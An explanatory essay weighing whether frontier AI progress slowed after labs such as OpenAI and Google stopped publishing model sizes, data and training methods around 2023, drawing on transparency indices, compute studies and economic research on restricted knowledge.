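# Whether frontier AI progress slowed after labs stopped publishing model details

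## What the labs stopped publishing and what a slowdown would mean

A small number of companies build frontier AI models, the most capable models available at a given date. Until about 2022, the leading labs usually published papers describing each model's size, the text it was trained on, and how the training ran. From 2023, most of them gave far less detail. Researchers disagree about whether this slowed AI progress. Research groups had long advanced the field by building on each other's published methods, but models kept improving after the labs began publishing less.

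Disclosure here means publishing a model's size, architecture, training compute, data and training method. It is separate from releasing the model, since a company can describe a model in detail while keeping it on its own servers, or let anyone download it while explaining little about how it was made.

### From the GPT-3 paper to the GPT-4 report

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are language models built by OpenAI. Such programs learn to predict the next piece of a text and use that skill to answer questions, translate and write code. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave GPT-3's size as 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It also included a table of the number of layers, width, batch size and learning rate for eight models, the smallest with 125 million parameters.

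Their account of the data was nearly as full. They began with 45 terabytes of text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filtered it down to 570 gigabytes. They added a collection of pages that other sites had linked to, two collections of books and the English Wikipedia, and listed the share of each in the final mixture. Each model read 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The paper even reports that a bug in the filtering left some questions from standard tests in the training data, and that OpenAI could not afford to train the model again. The main gap was the two book collections, which the paper identifies only as Books1 and Books2.

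OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) is about a hundred pages long but omits nearly everything the earlier paper had covered, as stated in a sentence near the start.

| Item | GPT-3 paper (2020) | GPT-4 report (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 175 billion parameters | Withheld |
| Architecture | Transformer with 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and 96 attention heads | "Transformer-style", no more |
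| Data sources | Five, with token counts and shares | "Publicly available" and licensed data |
| Amount of training | 300 billion tokens | Withheld |
| Training compute | A chart covering every model size | Withheld; charts set GPT-4's compute to 1 |
| Hardware | V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster | Withheld |
| Training method | Procedure, batch sizes and learning rates | Next-token prediction, then human feedback; no settings |
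| Test results | Dozens of language tests | Language tests and professional exams |
| Risks | Sections on misuse, bias and energy use | A separate "system card" on risks and safeguards |

The transformer is a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Almost every large language model uses some form of it, so a rival learns very little from the word. "Human feedback" is shorthand for a method in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained further to give answers like the ones they prefer. OpenAI had already published research on that method too.

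The GPT-4 report does contain one significant technical result, a prediction of the model's final error that OpenAI made before training had finished. OpenAI used the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the error in predicting text, C is training compute, and a, b and c are constants fitted to models with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. As compute rises, the error falls smoothly towards c. But the report doesn't give the constants, and its charts show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. A competitor could learn that such forecasts work at this scale but would lack the numbers to repeat this one. The missing numbers also make it harder to measure progress from outside. Outsiders can calculate GPT-3's training compute from its published size and token count, but they can only estimate GPT-4's.

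OpenAI's stated reasons for withholding details of GPT-4 were "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, defended the decision in interviews quoted in Vice's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy*. He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time to build and that many companies wanted to do the same thing. On safety, he said that matters get complicated whenever a model reaches a new level of ability. OpenAI had begun in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to encourage its researchers to share papers and code, but Sutskever now said "we were wrong" about that early openness.

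Critics suspected other motives. Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic observed that hiding training data also makes it harder for artists and writers to sue. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, thought OpenAI was protecting its market position, since others with the same resources could do what it was doing. His complaint also weakens the argument that secrecy holds the frontier back, because if well-funded rivals could match OpenAI anyway, withholding the details slowed them little. OpenAI's appeal to competition makes sense only if the details would have helped its rivals.

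### A gradual and uneven change

Openness was already partial before March 2023, though that date is a convenient marker and OpenAI's change then was sharp. OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, the trained parameters needed to run the model. Its public repository for the GPT-3 paper holds text samples, statistics on the training data and a short "model card", but not the model. GPT-3.5, the series behind the first version of ChatGPT in November 2022, never had a full technical paper of its own. *Tracing the Evolution of Information Transparency for OpenAI's GPT Models* (Xu and Mustafaraj, 2024) covers nine documents on the models from GPT-1 to GPT-4, none of them about GPT-3.5.

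Xu and Mustafaraj also found that not every kind of disclosure declined. Over the years, OpenAI became clearer about its models' limitations and permitted uses but more opaque about how it built them. The GPT-4 system card fits that pattern. Disclosure therefore improved in some respects for regulators and customers but got worse for researchers who wanted to build better models. The information those researchers need is the kind that bears on the pace of progress.

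Google stopped publishing model details later than OpenAI. In 2022 its two AI laboratories were still publishing in detail. DeepMind disclosed the size of its Chinchilla model and the amount of training data, and used them to argue that the field had been dividing its compute badly between the two. Google's paper on PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, described the data, the hardware and the training run. Google released PaLM 2 in May 2023, two months after GPT-4, and withheld the model's size and the details of its architecture from the report.

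Restrictions then extended beyond the reports that accompany products to research papers in general. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had toughened its internal review and placed a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, as Fortune (2026) later recounted. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). One researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), doubted that the company would now publish the transformer papers "for general use". A six-month embargo delays other laboratories by at most six months on that one idea, provided the paper does appear. The reported review process may also have stopped some papers altogether, and nobody outside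 the company can count those.

Other developers were more open during the same years. Meta released its first LLaMA model to researchers in February 2023, with a paper on its data and training. Stanford HAI's *AI Spring?* (2023), written in the week of GPT-4's release, discussed Meta's model alongside several other open releases, including a chatbot that the company Together released with its source code, weights and training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek published both weights and methods, most famously for its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Meta later disclosed less. In 2025 it let anyone download Llama 4 but issued no technical report for it, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) pointed out.

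As a result, many recent methods stayed public, and much of that work came from developers at or slightly behind the frontier. But the companies with the strongest models disclosed the least about those models.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities, is the closest thing to a yearly measure of what developers disclose. It was meant to track whether they become more or less transparent over time. Each developer gets one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators it satisfies, such as whether it states how much compute went into its model. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.69 in December 2025.

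Changes in measurement may explain much of the apparent rise and fall in openness in those figures. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), the second edition, kept the 100 indicators but changed its method of gathering answers. The researchers asked companies to fill in a report, where in 2023 they had searched for public information themselves. Through these reports, companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which accounts for much of the 21-point rise, although OpenAI's score rose by only one point.

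*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) then changed most of the test. Of its 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were revised and only 9 stayed the same. Some became stricter. A company could once earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. The index also added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. Only seven companies submitted reports, so the researchers compiled reports for the other six, which scored about half as much on average. Any of these changes could have contributed to the 17-point fall, and the averages alone cannot separate their effects from a real decline in transparency.

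Comparing the same companies over time helps somewhat. Of the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, seven scored lower in 2025. Six companies appear in all three editions, and their scores moved in different directions between 2023 and 2025. Meta fell by 23 points and OpenAI by 13, Google barely changed, and Anthropic rose by 10, Amazon by 27 and AI21 Labs by 41. The firmest evidence is individual facts that a company disclosed and later stopped disclosing. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs had given the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens but later gave no figure.

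Two features of the Index limit its use for the question of progress, whatever one makes of the changes in method. It began seven months after the GPT-4 report, so it has no reading from the more open period. And its total covers much that would not help anyone build a model, such as usage policies, bug bounties and protection for whistleblowers. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest mark in the Index's history, with models that were nowhere near the frontier. The scores by topic are more to the point. In the 2025 edition Wan and colleagues awarded these shares of the available points:

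| Developer and model | Acquiring data | Properties of the data | Compute | Model information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 20% | 22% | 75% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 17% | 20% | 44% | 75% |

"Model information" includes size and architecture. The three American companies with closed models disclosed almost nothing on these topics, while the two companies that released weights disclosed a fair amount about the model but little about the data. OpenAI scored much higher on risks (60%) and safeguards (80%), roughly as Xu and Mustafaraj's reading of the older documents would suggest. Wan and colleagues add that developers were least open about the models that, by outside estimates, used the most compute.

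They also collected the companies' explanations. Anthropic, in its standard wording, cited competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google said more specifically that competitors could work out its approach from the number of operations in a training run, together with the parameter count, the architecture and a summary of the data. Google evidently thought even these few details would help a rival, which is some evidence that disclosure matters, though Google has an interest in thinking so.

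### What progress depends on

How much a lab loses when its rivals stop publishing depends on where its own improvement comes from. One source is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A lab can increase its compute without rivals' papers by buying or renting more chips and running them for longer, although those papers can show that the expense is worthwhile.

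Algorithmic efficiency rises when better methods or data reduce the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a new technique lets a laboratory match last year's model with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Publication spreads such gains between laboratories, as it did with Chinchilla. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on about twenty tokens per parameter, and it outperformed a DeepMind model four times its size that had used the same compute. Any laboratory that read the paper could apply the lesson to its next training run at no extra cost.

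Data overlaps with efficiency, because training on cleaner or better-chosen text produces a better model with the same compute. It is also a separate input, which companies license from publishers, commission from human experts or generate with other models. Other labs can copy a published data recipe, just as they can copy a published algorithm, but not a company's licence or its private collection of user conversations.

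The last input is inference compute, the compute a model uses when it answers. It mattered less in GPT-3's day, when models mostly replied straight away. Developers now use reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success) to train reasoning models to work through long intermediate steps before answering, and for these models inference compute matters a great deal. A reasoning model can often score higher by working for longer. This complicates any history of progress, since a rise in test scores may come from a larger training run, a better method or more computation per question.

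### Three meanings of "slowed"

The claim that secrecy slowed AI can mean three things, and the evidence for each is different. Let y(t) be the capability of the best model at time t, on a scale where steady progress makes a straight line, y(t) = α + βt. The slope β is the growth rate.

Progress might fall behind its earlier trend and then continue at the old rate. This would happen if laboratories lost some months rediscovering a method that a rival had kept secret. The trend line would shift down by some amount δ but keep its slope β, delaying every later milestone by δ/β. If the laboratories eventually made up the lost ground, the gap would close.

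A fall in the growth rate is more serious because the gap keeps widening. If the slope drops from β to β − γ, capability is γT below the old trend line after T years. Secrecy could have this effect if the steady exchange of ideas had been raising the rate of improvement.

Finally, progress might be slower than it would have been if the labs had kept publishing. That difference is the loss due to secrecy. Measuring it would mean comparing actual progress with a scenario nobody has observed. The loss could exist without a visible slowdown, because progress could have sped up after 2023 and still fallen short of what open publication would have brought.

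A trend line can show a lasting fall in the growth rate. The usual method is to look for a breakpoint, a date at which the fitted line changes slope, and check whether the line is flatter afterwards. A trend line can also show a drop in level, but with less certainty, because only a few models advance the frontier in any year and one unusually strong or weak release can hide a delay of several months. It cannot show how much secrecy slowed progress, which requires evidence about the particular inputs that publication affects or about how fast withheld ideas got out.

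Even a visible bend in the trend would be hard to attribute to secrecy. Labs reduced disclosure at different times over several years, and those training models in 2023 could still draw on everything in the papers published from 2020 to 2022. Any effect of secrecy should therefore build up slowly, without a sudden change in March 2023. Many other things also changed in the same period.

A straight trend line can mislead in the other direction, because faster growth in another input may have hidden the loss. This is called masking. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which together equal a twelvefold increase in compute. If secrecy then cuts the yearly efficiency gain to twofold while new investment raises compute growth to sixfold, the product is still twelve and the trend line stays straight. With open publication and the same investment,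 the product would have been eighteen.

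## The case that secrecy slows frontier progress

Within eighteen months of the GPT-4 report, several researchers had warned that closed labs would hold the field back. In *Publish or profit* (Hemmadi, 2024), Sara Hooker, then vice-president of the research arm of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said that "this tightening has real implications for progress". Hooker argued that the field still has few researchers and they depend heavily on one another, so less sharing affects when and where discoveries happen. Hooker thought reduced sharing could set a field back by decades.

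Rishi Bommasani, one of the Stanford researchers behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index, said that "the successes of the 2010s with deep learning came about through significant transparency", citing shared datasets, models and code (Lazzaro, 2023, *AI’s big players all flunked a major transparency assessment of their LLMs*). (Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, underlies all the models discussed here.) *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024) reports similar worries. Josh Albrecht, chief technology officer of the start-up Imbue, said the new secrecy had "put a damper on academic investigations". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, feared that without public money for computing, only "a really narrow set of actors" would hold the important insights.

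These are different claims. Bommasani was explaining past success, and Albrecht was describing universities. Only Hooker spoke directly about the pace of the field, and gave no estimate beyond "decades". Some of the speakers also worked for companies that kept secrets. Cohere held back proprietary data and some performance improvements, and Anthropic published its safety research but not its findings on capabilities. This suggests the companies saw value in what they withheld, but it doesn't show how much secrecy slows frontier progress.

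### How withholding research could slow the frontier

Labs that don't publish can waste effort on work a rival has already done. Suppose five labs each have time to test 100 ideas from the same list of 500. If each could see what the others had tried, together they could test all 500. If each chooses at random without knowing what the others have tried, the chance that no lab tests a given idea is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so together they test only about 336 different ideas. The other 164 or so experiments are repeats. Labs that favour the same ideas would waste more, and labs with different specialities would waste less.

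Labs duplicated some work even when they published openly. Researchers seldom wrote up failed experiments, and careful labs often repeat a rival's published experiment to check whether the result holds for their own models. Measuring the extra duplication since 2023 would require the labs' internal experiment records, which they also keep private.

Secrecy may slow progress more when ideas that would work well together stay in separate companies. ChatGPT, for example, combined openly published ideas, including Google's transformer and OpenAI's own work on training transformers to predict text. Its method of training on human ratings drew on a 2017 paper that OpenAI researchers wrote with colleagues at DeepMind, a rival lab. Albergotti credits the wide circulation of the transformer paper with speeding up the development of large language models, including GPT. Without that paper, OpenAI would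 have had to invent the transformer, or something as good, before it could build GPT-3.

Simple counting shows why this loss could be large. If five labs each hold ten useful private ideas, the 50 ideas make 1,225 possible pairs. Each lab can try only the 45 pairs among its own ideas, so together they can try 225, fewer than one in five. Most pairs are worthless, so the count exaggerates the damage. But while a lab that rediscovers a rival's method after six months has lost six months, a combination that nobody tries delays everything that might have followed from it, and enough missed combinations would lower the growth rate.

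Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. Labs had trained large models on too little text for almost two years before Chinchilla, and anyone could have spotted this from the numbers in the GPT-3 paper. The leading closed labs no longer publish those numbers.

In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recently questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta about the risk of losing control of their systems. METR, where Cotra works, had to show in advance how each question bore on that risk, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. In Cotra's account, this left no room to discover problems that nobody had thought of. New considerations came up as soon as the companies had finished their redactions and more people could discuss the answers. Cotra's concern is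 safety. Secrecy should do less harm to capabilities, because labs have a stronger commercial motive to catch errors that make their models weaker, but well-funded labs still missed the error of this kind that Chinchilla exposed.

Finally, secrecy prevents academics from building on the labs' methods. Universities worked on neural networks for decades before technology companies took them up. When the companies hired those academics in the 2010s, they promised to let them keep publishing, so results flowed back to the universities. Albergotti illustrates the value of this exchange with RISC, a simplified design for computer processors. IBM came up with it in 1975 but had no business use for it. Five years later, researchers at Berkeley heard about the idea and developed it with government funding. RISC processors now run practically every smartphone.

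AI start-ups now publish little of their work in research papers. 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, reported on a study by John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who investigates how science works, and colleagues. They searched for papers from all 317 AI start-ups that had reached a value of $1 billion between 1998 and 2025. At more than half, no employee had ever been first or corresponding author of a paper. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had been first or corresponding author of five or more. The study did not count blog posts and technical reports, where many companies now announce their work, and it excluded Google and Meta because they are not start-ups.

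Secrecy is only one reason why universities have fallen behind. Daniel Zhang of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told Albergotti that one of the complaints he hears most from Stanford researchers is a lack of compute for their doctoral work. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* quotes Hooker's later statement that the growth in compute had "marginalized academia from meaningfully participating in AI progress". A university group with the full GPT-4 recipe still couldn't have afforded to follow it, but it could have studied the method, tested parts of it on small models and suggested improvements. The loss from secrecy here is the value of that less expensive work.

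### What restricted knowledge cost in other fields

Economists have measured what happens to research when access to knowledge changes abruptly. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied the race to sequence the human genome, or read the order of the chemical units in human DNA. In 2001 the company Celera had sequenced 1,682 genes that the publicly funded Human Genome Project had not yet reached, about 6% of the genes now known. Anyone could view Celera's data, and academics could use it for non-commercial research, but Celera banned redistribution, and firms needed a licence to sell anything they developed from it. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it, in 2002 or 2003.

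By 2009 Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 scientific publications each, against 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. About 3% of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, against 5.4% of the others. Celera's genes may have been less promising, because the public project had targeted some medically important genes early. Williams therefore adjusted for how much scientists had published on each gene before 2001, which reduced the shortfall to 20% to 30%. Williams also followed individual genes over time and found that research on them increased in the first year after the restriction ended.

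The most informative test used only Celera's genes. It compared the 1,047 that became free in 2002 with the 635 that became free in 2003, two groups that had looked alike in earlier research. Publications per year soon evened out, but scientists had linked fewer of the 2003 genes to diseases or other traits, and that gap persisted. The results were consistent with an extra year of restriction causing the permanent loss of a year of research, which would appear on a trend line as a lasting drop in level.

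AI labs hide methods that Celera would have let anyone look at, which suggests a larger loss for each idea. But Williams measured research that other people did with Celera's data, so the study does not show that sequencing itself slowed. Many observers believed that Celera's arrival had sped up sequencing by pushing the public project to move its target date from 2005 to 2003.

Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, examined a case in which access became easier. The chemical company DuPont controlled two techniques for engineering laboratory mice and placed strict conditions on academics who wanted to use the animals. In the late 1990s it signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that gave academics free licences and made the mice available through a non-profit supplier. Murray and colleagues used difference-in-differences, comparing the change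 in citations to 130 papers that had each introduced one of these mice with the change for 2,041 papers on mice that the agreements did not affect. If citations to both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, any extra change in the first group is the effect of openness.

Annual citations to the newly accessible mice rose by 30% relative to the others. The increase was 22% in the first three years after a two-year adjustment period and 43% after that. Most of the increase came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had not cited a given mouse before rose by 38%, while the 13% rise among those who had cited it before was too small to distinguish from chance. This supports the argument about combining ideas, because openness brought in people who took the research in new directions.

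The comparison with AI labs is imperfect because the papers describing the mice were always public, and only access to the animals changed. The nearest equivalent is a company releasing a model's weights, rather than publishing its training method. Almost all of the later research also involved public institutions, so the result provides little evidence about how fast a wealthy company can advance without its rivals' help.

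A third study, *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022), examines actual secrecy. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, then lifted nearly all of the orders at the end of November 1945. An invention filed in 1940 could therefore stay hidden for years, but one filed in 1945 for only months. Gross compared secret patents with others of the same type and filing year, and tested whether the difference in later citations depended on how long secrecy had lasted. Among patents from inventors and firms without wartime research contracts, secret ones filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than secret ones filed in 1940. Gross found no such effect for contractors, who could ask for permission to share an invention with suppliers.

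The secrecy orders did limit the spread of knowledge. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became more common in books and in the text of other patents only from 1945. The damage to later invention then faded. Patents filed three or four years after an invention were more likely to cite it if it had spent less time in secrecy, but the difference shrank in later patents. Gross describes a missing generation of follow-on inventions, after which research caught up. This effect was milder than the lasting delay Williams found.

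Wartime secrecy, like secrecy at AI labs, hid the technical content itself. But the government imposed it and often kept inventors from selling their inventions, whereas AI labs choose what to withhold and sell access to the result. Gross also found that secrecy orders did less to discourage large firms from patenting than small ones. Frontier labs are large and their researchers can share ideas internally, so they look more like the firms that the orders discouraged less.

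The three studies make harm to outside research likely, and effects of 15% to 30% are large enough to matter. None of them measures how fast a field's leading firms progress. Applying the figures to frontier AI would mean assuming that the leading labs depend on one another's work about as much as outsiders depended on Celera's genes or DuPont's mice.

It would also mean assuming that openness leaves the labs' own effort unchanged. A company might invest less in research if it had to give the results away. In the final version of their mouse study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) found that researchers created no fewer new engineered mice after access opened, but academics have reasons to do research besides profit. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses a formal model to argue that openness would reduce AI companies' effort. In the model, labs compete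 for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe that faster research makes more likely. If every lab published its capability findings at once, the labs would choose to slow down, because none could get ahead and each lab's research would add to the danger from all of them. With Gan's illustrative numbers, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Labs that publish everything take 69 months, the same as labs under a common rule.

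Gan took several of those numbers from a scenario, and the model describes a future period in which the labs face a high risk of disaster, so it can't show what openness would have done in 2023. It does point to a gap in the case against secrecy, because publishing makes each experiment more useful but could also lead companies to run fewer of them.

### What the trends should show

If secrecy slows progress, the effects should be clearer in some trends than in others, and they may be delayed. Albrecht told Albergotti that the largest and most successful AI companies were "really building off stuff that was developed at Google or in academia". On this argument, labs can keep building for years on ideas that others published before 2023, and progress will slow only when few of those ideas are left to use.

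| Trend | If secrecy already slows the frontier | If labs still live off older papers |
|---|---|---|
| Combined benchmark scores | A flatter line after 2023, unless faster growth in compute masks it | The old slope for some years, then a bend |
| Length of task that models can complete | Slower doubling after 2023, with the same exception | The old doubling time at first, slower later |
| Training compute | Steady or faster growth, as labs buy what they cannot learn | Little change at first |
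| Algorithmic efficiency at the frontier | Smaller yearly gains | Smaller gains first in techniques invented after 2022 |
| Time for a withheld method to reach rivals | Long | Long for recent methods; older ones are already public |

Algorithmic efficiency is a more direct test of a slowdown than benchmark scores or task lengths, because growth in training compute cannot mask a loss in it. The time methods take to spread also matters. If rivals work out a withheld method within three months, secrecy has delayed them by about three months on that method, however valuable it is. Secrecy would therefore slow progress substantially only if delays were long or many ideas never got out.

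The lag argument is harder to test because its supporters can always say that the stock of old ideas has not yet run out, so they need to specify how long the lag is. Suppose papers take an average of m years to affect frontier models, with exponentially distributed delays (many short ones and a few very long). If publication drops all at once, the share of the eventual slowdown that has arrived t years later is 1 − e^(−t/m). From March 2023 to December 2026, t is 3.75 years. By then, 85% of the slowdown would have arrived if the average lag were two years, 61% if it were four, and 31% if it were ten.

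Past cases support the shorter lags. OpenAI released its first GPT model a year after the transformer paper, GPT-3 after three years and ChatGPT after a little more than five. A training recipe such as Chinchilla's can spread even faster. If lags average two to four years, more than half of any slowdown should have appeared by the end of 2026. But publication declined gradually and only partially, so the effect would build more slowly than the formula implies and might never become large.

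Hooker proposed another way to look for the lag, by comparing technologies that began before and after labs started sharing less. Multimodal models, which handle images and other formats as well as text, appeared after that change. Hooker told Hemmadi in 2024 that, as a result, proprietary multimodal models were far ahead of open ones, while the gap was smaller for language models, which labs had started on when they shared more. But multimodal models were also newer, so open developers had had less time to catch up. The comparison also measures the gap between closed and open models, which secrecy can widen by slowing open models without slowing the frontier.

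Applying the same idea to the frontier alone gives a better test. If abilities that labs developed mostly after 2022 have improved as fast as older ones did at the same stage, without more compute, the lag argument is much weaker. Reasoning models are an obvious case to test, although researchers published some of their precursors before labs stopped sharing model details.

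## The cases that secrecy cost the frontier little and that trends cannot tell

The argument that secrecy did little to slow frontier progress rests mostly on research into other questions, such as why some models score higher than others or how much insiders at AI companies know. The findings suggest that compute matters more than any one published idea, and that large labs can invent or soon learn most of the methods they need.

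### Compute, internal research and leaks

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is a model's score, c is its training compute, δ is the gain that all developers shared in a given period, ν is a particular company's advantage (its "secret sauce"), and ε is the remainder. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The left-hand side rose by 2.5 between them. Extra compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company advantages 0.3, while GPT-4.5's poor efficiency by OpenAI's standards subtracted 1.3. Mertens and colleagues conclude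 that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier.

A small share of the total can still amount to a long delay. The shared gain of 0.7 was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. If open publication had doubled that gain, GPT-4.5 would have scored about 92% instead of 85%. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), cites fivefold yearly growth in compute. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed about 15 months to get the same improvement from more compute. Most of the period over which the shared gain was measured also came after labs had begun to disclose less, so secrecy may be one reason the gain was modest.

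Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates of compute for several closed models, but compute remained the main factor without them. They excluded ten reasoning models, and when they included them, frontier progress appeared to depend somewhat less on compute. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the estimated company advantage over small developers was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Mertens and colleagues also warn that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume, which would weaken the view that secrecy hardly matters.

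Large labs may need less from their rivals because they do so much research themselves. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws (formulas that predict performance from compute) and reasoning models. Labs spend most of their compute on experiments, so a rich lab can test more ideas and check whether they still work at large scale. But OpenAI and Google developed the first two while they could read each other's papers, and only reasoning models came after labs stopped publishing model details.

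Chinchilla may be weaker evidence that publication speeds up the frontier than it first appears. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) attributes 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers and to Chinchilla's new balance between model size and data. Google's labs published both. But *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (Buck and Anders, 2026) reports that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew Chinchilla's scaling laws before DeepMind published them. If so, the paper mainly helped labs outside the leading group.

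Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that AI companies have "that much secret sauce" and often hears gossip about one company from friends at another. Researchers also take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes frontier companies hiring from the same small pool. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that trade secret law does not stop employees from using their general knowledge and skill at the next company. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) found that when AI staff move, the productivity gains that spread between firms are two to three times those from other IT staff moving, though the comparison was not specific to frontier labs. Rivals can also imitate a method without an informant. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has shown that something is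 possible, others work hard to do it too.

Some secrets are much easier to keep than others. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Customers can see that a reasoning model works through long intermediate steps, but a subtle training trick may leave no sign outsiders can detect. According to the RAND report, some advantages are likely to last weeks and others years. By Buck and Anders's count, OpenAI kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for ten months.

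In the essay series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner disputes the claim about compute, arguing that the algorithmic breakthroughs now under way will matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He also thinks that labs guard these breakthroughs poorly. If he is right about both, secrecy could still have little effect on frontier progress, because rivals would soon obtain the breakthroughs.

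If secrecy did little to slow the frontier, benchmark scores and the length of tasks that models can complete should have kept improving at least as fast as before, and any change in pace should have followed a change in compute. Training compute should have grown because labs had more money and good evidence that scale works. Algorithmic efficiency at the frontier should have kept rising at about its old rate, and rivals should have learned withheld methods within months. Steady gains on benchmarks are weak evidence for this view, since more compute could have made up for slower algorithmic progress. A clear fall in efficiency gains would be strong evidence against it, and so would a long list of valuable methods that rivals took years to match.

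### Whether secrecy attracts investment

Secrecy could even speed up progress by giving companies more reason to pay for research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), seven years before the GPT-4 report, though he did not endorse secrecy. A company that publishes an idea lets rivals use it without sharing the cost of finding it. Economists in the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter therefore argue that a temporary monopoly encourages innovation. A general rule of openness could reduce research spending enough to slow the field.

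Google seems to have reasoned similarly. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, drawing on a Washington Post report, says that Google began holding back AI papers until it had used their findings in its products, partly because it feared that its earlier papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT.

Bostrom acknowledges that companies have other reasons to invest. Doing research teaches a company how to use other people's discoveries. Copying takes time, so the inventor keeps a head start even after publishing. The inventor may also own something that the idea makes more valuable. For example, a lab with an unusually large stock of chips benefits in this way when it discovers a better way to train big models. Talented researchers often prefer employers that let them publish, so secrecy can make hiring harder. Bostrom weighs these points,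 along with the savings from less duplicated work, and concludes that there may be no general answer and that the effect would depend on the circumstances and the kind of openness.

Labs' openness before 2023 left many of these rewards in place. Gan's model, in which open labs slow down, assumes that they publish every finding immediately. Gan notes that delaying publication would restore part of the incentive to race. OpenAI described GPT-3 but kept its weights, and Google and DeepMind paid for PaLM and Chinchilla even though they published details of both. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) offers a precedent from computer security, where companies also argued that transparency would harm innovation. Transparency grew anyway and does not appear to have crippled the industry. However, labs now raise far more money than any of these examples involved, and investors with more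 at stake may care more about secrecy.

### Investment as a confounder or a consequence

If secrecy helped to attract investment, that changes the secrecy cost, meaning the loss compared with open publication. Investment in AI rose steeply after 2022, and the rise could fit into either of two causal chains:

- ChatGPT's success → more investment → more compute → faster progress
- Secrecy → higher expected profits → more investment → more compute → faster progress

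If the upper chain is right, ChatGPT's success also made labs more secretive, because they had more valuable products to protect. Investment and secrecy then rose together without either causing the other, which makes investment a confounder. An estimate of how much secrecy slowed progress has to remove investment's contribution, or the extra compute will make secrecy look harmless.

If the lower chain is right, secrecy caused the extra investment, and removing that investment would be a mistake. If the labs had kept publishing, they wouldn't have received that money or bought those chips.

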